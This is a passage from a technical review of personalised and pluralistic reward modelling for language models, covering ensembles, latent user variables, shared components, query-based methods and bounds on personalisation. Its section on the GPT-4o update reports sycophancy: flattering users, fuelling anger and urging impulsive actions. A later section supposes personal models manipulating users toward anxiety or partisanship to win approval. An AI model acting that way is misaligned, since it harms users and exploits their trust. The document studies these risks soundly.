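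Pooled training worked much worse for the minority when one group outnumbered the other ten to one. In one experiment the pooled reward model predicted only 42 per cent of the minority's choices, and in all three experiments the minority's win rate was 45 or 46 per cent. But the maximin policies learned from groups of equal size, so comparing them with the policies trained on the ten-to-one split would confuse the effect of the method with the effect of the data.

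Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much a group loses from getting the pooled policy instead of one trained only for it. The bound rises as the group becomes smaller and its preferences more distinctive. They call this an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward, but maximin training doesn't remove the conflict between groups' preferences, because it still produces one policy for everyone.

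### An ensemble that matches the population

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, use several reward models but don't try to work out which annotator belongs to which. They want the ensemble to be pairwise calibrated, which means that the share of its reward models that rank y above y′ matches the share of annotators who prefer y. The objective is to minimise the average of

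(share of reward models for y − share of annotators for y)².

In the example with two equally common tastes, one reward model that ranks by warmth and another that ranks by brevity would together match the split between A and B exactly. The method needs several votes on each pair of responses but no data about who cast them.

If every annotator's ranking corresponds to some reward model, an ensemble of k randomly sampled annotators' reward models estimates the true share of annotators who prefer one response to another with an average squared error of at most 1/(4k). With 25 reward models, this bound is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 10 percentage points. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt, so the researchers build an approximate one. They train one reward model on the vote shares, train the next on the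 remaining error, and readjust the weights after each addition.

The experiments used Llama 3 8B on three datasets with human votes and a fourth in which scores from existing models took the place of ten annotators. In many cases, two to four reward models matched the votes on new prompts better than any single model that always predicts the majority vote. The gains tapered off at around six models.

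That comparison is lenient, because a model that always sides with the majority predicts 100 per cent support for a response that 60 per cent of people prefer. A pooled Bradley-Terry model can predict 60 per cent, and in the example with A and B its prediction of an even split is exactly right. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the ensemble predicts vote shares better than one ordinary reward model. A stronger reason to use the ensemble is that each member ranks responses coherently, so developers can train a separate policy on each ranking, whereas optimising a single score usually leads to a single kind of response.

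The ensemble's members don't necessarily correspond to real groups of people, since many different ensembles imply the same vote shares. A developer could show a user one response from each policy, pick a policy at random for each request, or choose the policy that best fits what the user has said they want. Only the last option tailors the response to the user, and it requires information about them.

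### Inferring a user from a few answers

Poddar and colleagues infer a latent variable for each user, a short list of numbers, z, that summarises the user's taste. One network, the encoder, reads several of the user's comparisons and returns a probability distribution q over possible values of z. The reward model takes z as an extra input. Training both together maximises

E[log σ(r(x, y⁺, z) − r(x, y⁻, z))] − c KL(q ‖ p),

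where the average is over values of z drawn from q, p is a standard distribution that represents a user about whom nothing is known, and c sets how strongly training holds q near p. The expression on the left is the usual Bradley-Terry fit, made separately for each user.

Such inference can work quickly, as the example with two tastes shows. Before a new user answers anything, each taste has a probability of 50 per cent. If the user picks A over B, the probability that they care about warmth rises to 88 per cent, and a second such choice raises it to 98 per cent. The predicted chance that their next choice will be A rises from 50 per cent to 79 per cent after the first choice and 87 per cent after the second. Real tastes vary in far more than one way, so real users would have to answer more questions.

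For language models, the researchers propose that each user answer two to eight questions from a fixed survey. Two comparisons per annotator are enough to estimate how much people's preferences differ, but describing one person's preferences usually takes more.

*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that the reward model often makes no use of the latent variable z. It can fit the data fairly well from the prompt and response alone. The encoder then returns the same distribution for every user, which leaves a single model pooled across users.

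To remedy this, they create an opposite for each user, who makes the reverse choice on every pair. They train the encoder so that the two users' average values of z have opposite signs but their spreads are the same. An encoder that returns the same result for everyone can't meet this condition.

The table shows how often each model correctly predicted simulated users' choices. The top four rows come from Poddar and colleagues and the bottom two from Kim and Kim. The two papers used different base models, so figures are comparable only within the same row.

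| Test | Base model | Pooled | Latent variable | Latent variable with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs | GPT-2 | 94.9% | 100% | – |
| Pets, pairs on which users disagree | GPT-2 | 63.3% | 100% | – |
| Two types of user | GPT-2 | 49.8% | 74.8% | – |
| Four types of user | GPT-2 | 53.5% | 61.5% | – |
| Two types of user | Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| Four types of user | Llama 3.1 8B | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

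The pets test has two imaginary users who agree on the best and worst of four animals but disagree about cats and dogs. Personalisation gains 37 points on the pairs they dispute and 5 points over all pairs. The other users are also artificial, and each always chooses the response that scores higher on a single quality, such as honesty or helpfulness. Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which all these users agreed, so their pooled model was unlikely to do better than chance. The gain of 25 points for two types of user shows that the method can separate opposed tastes, but it is little guide to the gain on everyday prompts, many of which have a response that nearly everybody prefers.

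Kim and Kim's results are less encouraging. In their version of the pets test, both the original method and the repaired one clearly beat the pooled model. With the other artificial users, however, the original method did no better than the pooled model, and the repaired one gained between 1 and 5 points. With two types of user, the original method's latent variable responded to differences between users under some settings, but the method was still only about as accurate as the pooled model.

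Personal reward models also cause trouble in the next stage of training, because one user's scores may span hundreds of units and another's only a few. Poddar and colleagues replace each score with the average probability, under that user's model, that the response would beat the others in the data. This average, in effect a Borda score for one person, puts every user's scores between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show whether two users care equally strongly.

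### Shared components with personal weights

A different way to save data is to assume that everybody judges responses by the same few qualities and differs only in how much each quality matters. The score is then

r_u(x, y) = λ_u1 φ_1(x, y) + … + λ_uJ φ_J(x, y),

where φ_1 to φ_J are components that all users share and the λs are user u's weights. In the example, the components are warmth and brevity, and the two users have weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Training learns the components from everybody's comparisons. A new user then needs only J weights, which is far less to learn than a whole reward model.

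Reward factorisation and LoRe, two methods from 2025, both work this way. LoRe stands for low-rank reward modelling, where "low-rank" means that a few shared components generate all the personal scores. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld and co-workers report that about ten answers from a user were enough to estimate the weights. They tested the method with simulated and real users, and the real users preferred its responses to GPT-4o's default ones 67 per cent of the time. Because that comparison is with a finished chatbot, it doesn't show how much the method gains over a pooled reward model trained on the same data.

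*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) describes the evidence for personalised models as mixed. The papers that introduced these two methods report gains over pooled models, but a later comparison by Rezk and co-workers found that pooled models often did as well or better, both in predicting preferences and in the quality of the final responses.

One possible reason is that a personal model has to estimate a user's weights from only ten answers. If the user's true weights are close to the average, errors in those estimates may do more harm than the pooled model's failure to distinguish between users. A sensible design would start from the pooled weights and move away from them only as the user's answers accumulate.

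### Asking at the time of use

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) presents UserAlign, a method that personalizes responses without changing the language model. For a given prompt, the model writes a pool of responses, and UserAlign shows them to the user two at a time to compare. It aims to find the response the user is most likely to prefer to the model's default, with as few comparisons as possible.

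UserAlign represents each response as a list of numbers and assumes that the user's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with unknown weights on those numbers. It shows the user the response that scores highest under the current estimate of the weights and the one that could outscore it by the most under weights that are still plausible. It stops when no other response could score higher by more than a small margin.

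The method assumes every answer is free of error so that it can finish quickly. If a user picks A over B in the running example, it discards every combination of weights in which brevity counts for more than warmth. This is risky because if people choose their favourite only 88 per cent of the time, the chance that ten answers are all correct is 28 per cent. If the answers contradict one another, the method uses the weights that fit them best. The researchers argue that people are usually consistent within a short session about one task.

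The experiment had 960 paid participants. Half acted out a short character description, while the others followed their own preferences. Participants compared either images or answers to questions about food, and at the end judged the selected responses against the default. The table shows how often the selected response beat the default among people who followed their own preferences.

| Task and number of questions | UserAlign | Same number of random questions | Random response |
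|---|---|---|---|
| Food, 5 | 79.2% | 73.3% | 43.8% |
| Food, 10 | 85.8% | 76.7% | 43.8% |
| Images, 10 | 79.8% | 78.3% | 42.3% |
| Images, 20 | 82.4% | 79.2% | 42.3% |

These results are some of the best with real people, and they show that asking a few questions helps a lot. The choice of questions mattered for food but made little clear difference for images, where the gaps are smaller than the standard errors of about 3.5 points. The study also didn't test a pooled reward model choosing from the same responses. A meal suggestion that nearly everyone likes would also beat a dull default, so part of the gain may have nothing to do with personal taste.

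The main drawback is the time users spend making comparisons. Ten comparisons may be reasonable for choosing a holiday but are too many for rewording an email, and Pădurean and colleagues start over with each prompt. Asking more informative questions reduces the time needed. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues reached the same performance with half as many questions by picking those expected to reveal the most about the user.

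### When differences between users help

Disagreement among annotators causes problems for a pooled model, but it helps a system that learns shared components. If nearly all annotators care only about warmth, their choices provide very little information about how to measure brevity. The model may then misjudge which responses are brief and make poor recommendations to the few people who care about brevity, even if it has accurate weights for them.

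Kang measures how visible an error in the learned components is in users' choices. Suppose the learned components differ from the true ones by g, a list of J errors, for some response. This changes user u's score by λ_u · g, the sum of each component's error times the user's weight on that component. The error's visibility is the average of (λ_u · g)² over users. An error of 1 in brevity alone has a visibility of 0.5 if half of the users have a weight of 1 on brevity and the others ignore it, but only 0.001 if one user in a thousand has that weight.

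The diversity condition requires this average to stay above zero for every mistake that could change which response is best for someone, so the users' weights must together cover all the directions that matter for a recommendation. Having many users doesn't guarantee this, because users with identical weights provide no more coverage than one user.

Regret is the value users lose when they get the response the system ranks first instead of the one that is best for them. Kang proves that if the condition holds, a simple system that keeps refitting its model and acting on the current estimate has total regret within a fixed limit, however many interactions it has. If the condition fails, the total regret of every system in a broad class grows at least logarithmically with the number of interactions.

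The practical difference may be modest, because logarithms grow slowly. Regret exactly proportional to the logarithm of the number of interactions would only double between the thousandth interaction and the millionth. The theory assumes that every user's best response beats the runner-up by some minimum margin, which excludes people who like their top two responses about equally. It also covers a fixed, finite set of users, so it offers no guarantee for a new user whose tastes differ from those of everyone in the data.

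### What several responses can guarantee

A developer can also serve different tastes without learning anything about the user, by offering several responses and letting the user choose. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, prove that a suitable policy, sampled k times, can do at least as well as any policy that gives a single response, for an average of k/(k + 1) of users. That fraction is one half for one response, two thirds for two and 90 per cent for nine.

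The policy comes from a game with k + 1 players, each of whom offers one response and wins if the user likes it best. When all the players use the same equilibrium strategy, each wins 1/(k + 1) of the time, and nobody can do better by switching. If the developer samples k of the responses from this strategy and a rival offers the remaining one, the rival wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. The user therefore prefers one of the developer's samples at least k/(k + 1) of the time.

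No method can guarantee more in general. If people rank a very large number of responses in completely random orders, a given user has a 1/(k + 1) chance of preferring any new response to all k on offer.

Nash learning, the two-player version of this game, gives the best possible guarantee for a single response but may gain nothing from generating more. If 51 per cent of people prefer a blunt reply about tomorrow's presentation and 49 per cent prefer a warm one, it always produces the blunt reply. Even if it generates ten replies, 49 per cent of users would still prefer a warm one to any of them. A policy that writes each kind half the time does much better with only two samples, because a user has only a one in four chance of not seeing the kind they prefer. At most 13 per cent of users would then prefer any single rival reply to both samples.

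The guarantee concerns which response a user prefers but doesn't account for the time needed to read nine of them. Cai and Zheng suggest that a smaller model could use the user's features and past behaviour to predict their choice. That would save time but would again require personal data.

### Thin evidence about each person

Any personal model has difficulty with new users because it has little or no data on them. The usual approach is to start with the pooled model and adapt it gradually, using shared components or a latent variable to borrow information from other users. This works best for users who resemble someone already in the data. Users with unusual combinations of tastes have to provide more data, so the people whom pooling serves worst may also wait longest for a good personal model.

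A system can also infer the wrong values from a user's style choices. Suppose a user compares answers to political questions five times and picks the shorter one each time, and the shorter answers also leave out one side's case. A model that learns a latent variable from these choices could classify the user as partisan when they were only in a hurry. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't correct the error, because length and political slant vary together in all of them.

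In *EpiPersona*, Zhang and colleagues map each choice to an entry in a shared list of learned personas, then combine the result with the current situation to predict what the person will want now. They report better predictions than a range of other methods, particularly when the situation changes. Their data included PRISM, whose participants are real people.

But their illustration also shows the risk of inferring users' values from their preferences about style. Two people who like concise, direct responses, one at work and the other while shopping, both count as having an efficiency-driven persona. That persona may predict how long an answer they want to a question about spreadsheets, but it is poor evidence of how either would weigh efficiency against kindness when deciding on a parent's care. A cautious developer would use choices about style to adjust only style, and would ask users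 directly about anything that touches on their values.

Privacy is another reason for restraint. Poddar and colleagues point out that their method needs only a few comparisons and no other personal information, but someone's choices between answers about prayer, alcohol or depression may reveal their religion or health. A short list of numbers inferred from those choices may still contain that information.

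Several of the methods reduce the exposure. UserAlign can discard a user's answers once it has chosen a response, and a calibrated ensemble doesn't require voters' identities. A system with shared components could keep each user's weights on that user's device. All of these choices sacrifice some accuracy or convenience, because a system that doesn't store users' answers has to keep asking them the same questions.

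### Approval and the GPT-4o update

A personal model that predicts approval perfectly may still serve its user badly, because people often approve of flattery. OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-4o, a model that served everyone. It released an update to the model in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company wrote that the update had made the model try to please users by flattering them, validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

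OpenAI attributed the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. Before release, automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the new version.

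OpenAI pooled the ratings and released one update to everybody, rather than training a model for each user. The company said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations could make sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a general effect. The episode therefore shows what can go wrong when developers optimise for users' immediate approval, whether or not they personalise the model.

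Personalisation could make this problem better or worse. It would let users who dislike flattery avoid it, which a pooled reward can't allow if most ratings favour flattery. But it would also identify the people who respond most to flattery and give them more of it, and some of them may be harmed most by it. OpenAI's response included plans to give users more control over the model's behaviour, on the grounds that no single default could suit everyone.

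Users' later judgments are a better target than their immediate approval, because people often revise their ratings after acting on a response. Delayed judgments are harder to collect, but even a few would help a developer check whether a personal reward model has learned to favor responses that please users but work against their interests.

### When the model shapes what the user sees

Optimisation can make a tentative guess about a user hard to correct. In the example with A and B, about 1.4 per cent of people who want brevity would pick the warm response twice in a row by chance. The system would then assign a 98 per cent probability to their wanting warmth. If it used a score gap of 2 and β = 0.1 to train a policy that was initially equally likely to write either response, the trained policy would write the brief one about once in 500 million attempts. These users would almost never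 get the chance to choose the brief response and correct the mistake.

The same thing would happen to somebody who really did want warmth and later changed their mind. Their old preference would determine which responses they saw, and their reactions to those responses would be the only new evidence. Weaker optimisation helps, because with β = 1 the policy would still write the brief response 12 per cent of the time. Developers can also give old answers less weight, occasionally show a response that doesn't fit the user's profile, and let users inspect and reset their profiles.

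On political and moral questions, a personal model is likely to narrow the information a user sees. Halpern, Procaccia and their co-authors cite this risk of echo chambers as a reason to avoid a model for every user. Pooled models also narrow information by giving everyone the same small range of answers, and a user with minority views may find more variety in a personal model. The risk depends on whether the system adapts only the presentation or also chooses which facts and objections the user sees.

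A system can also manipulate users, raising its predicted reward by changing them as well as its responses. Over many conversations, it might make a user more anxious or more partisan if that makes the user easier to please. Training on separate comparisons creates little incentive for this, since each choice is made before the user changes. The incentive is stronger when developers train for approval or engagement over months, and a detailed model of one person would predict which appeals work on them.

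Some responses harm people who aren't using the system. A user may highly value a cruel message to a former colleague, and r_u doesn't include the colleague's interests. A more accurate personal score makes this worse, because the policy gets better at giving the user what they want. Preventing the harm requires something outside the personal score, such as a rule that removes certain responses for every user before the system ranks the rest.

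### Where to set the bounds

The usual proposal is to divide control into layers. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen, Röttger and Hale, 2023) suggests that governments set limits nobody can change, companies add their own restrictions or requirements, and users adjust the model's behaviour within both. Gârbacea's bounded personalisation instead divides behaviour by subject, letting tone vary between users but not factual accuracy. The two proposals can be combined, since someone has to decide which layer controls which subject.

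Halpern, Procaccia and their co-authors would keep the ensemble of models small, partly for practical reasons and partly to prevent extreme tailoring. With eight policies, users can each have the one that suits them best, but they share it with many others, and outsiders can audit all eight.

A small ensemble may still contain an extreme member, so Halpern and colleagues also propose removing outliers. They score each reward model by how often it contradicts a randomly chosen annotator, and prove that outliers make up a limited share of any well-calibrated ensemble. The guarantee is weak where people are divided. In MultiPref, the average majority was 63 per cent, so even the best possible reward model contradicts annotators at least 37 per cent of the time. The theorem limits the share of outliers only if an outlier is defined as a model that contradicts annotators more than twice as often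 as the best possible model does, which here means more than 74 per cent of the time.

Differing from most annotators is also a poor measure of how harmful a reward model is. A model that gives high scores to very formal prose could differ from most annotators without harming anyone, and a model that doesn't penalise a widely shared prejudice could be harmful even if its scores match most annotators' preferences. A developer who wants to exclude harmful behaviour therefore has to define harm separately, and that definition will apply even to users who reject it.
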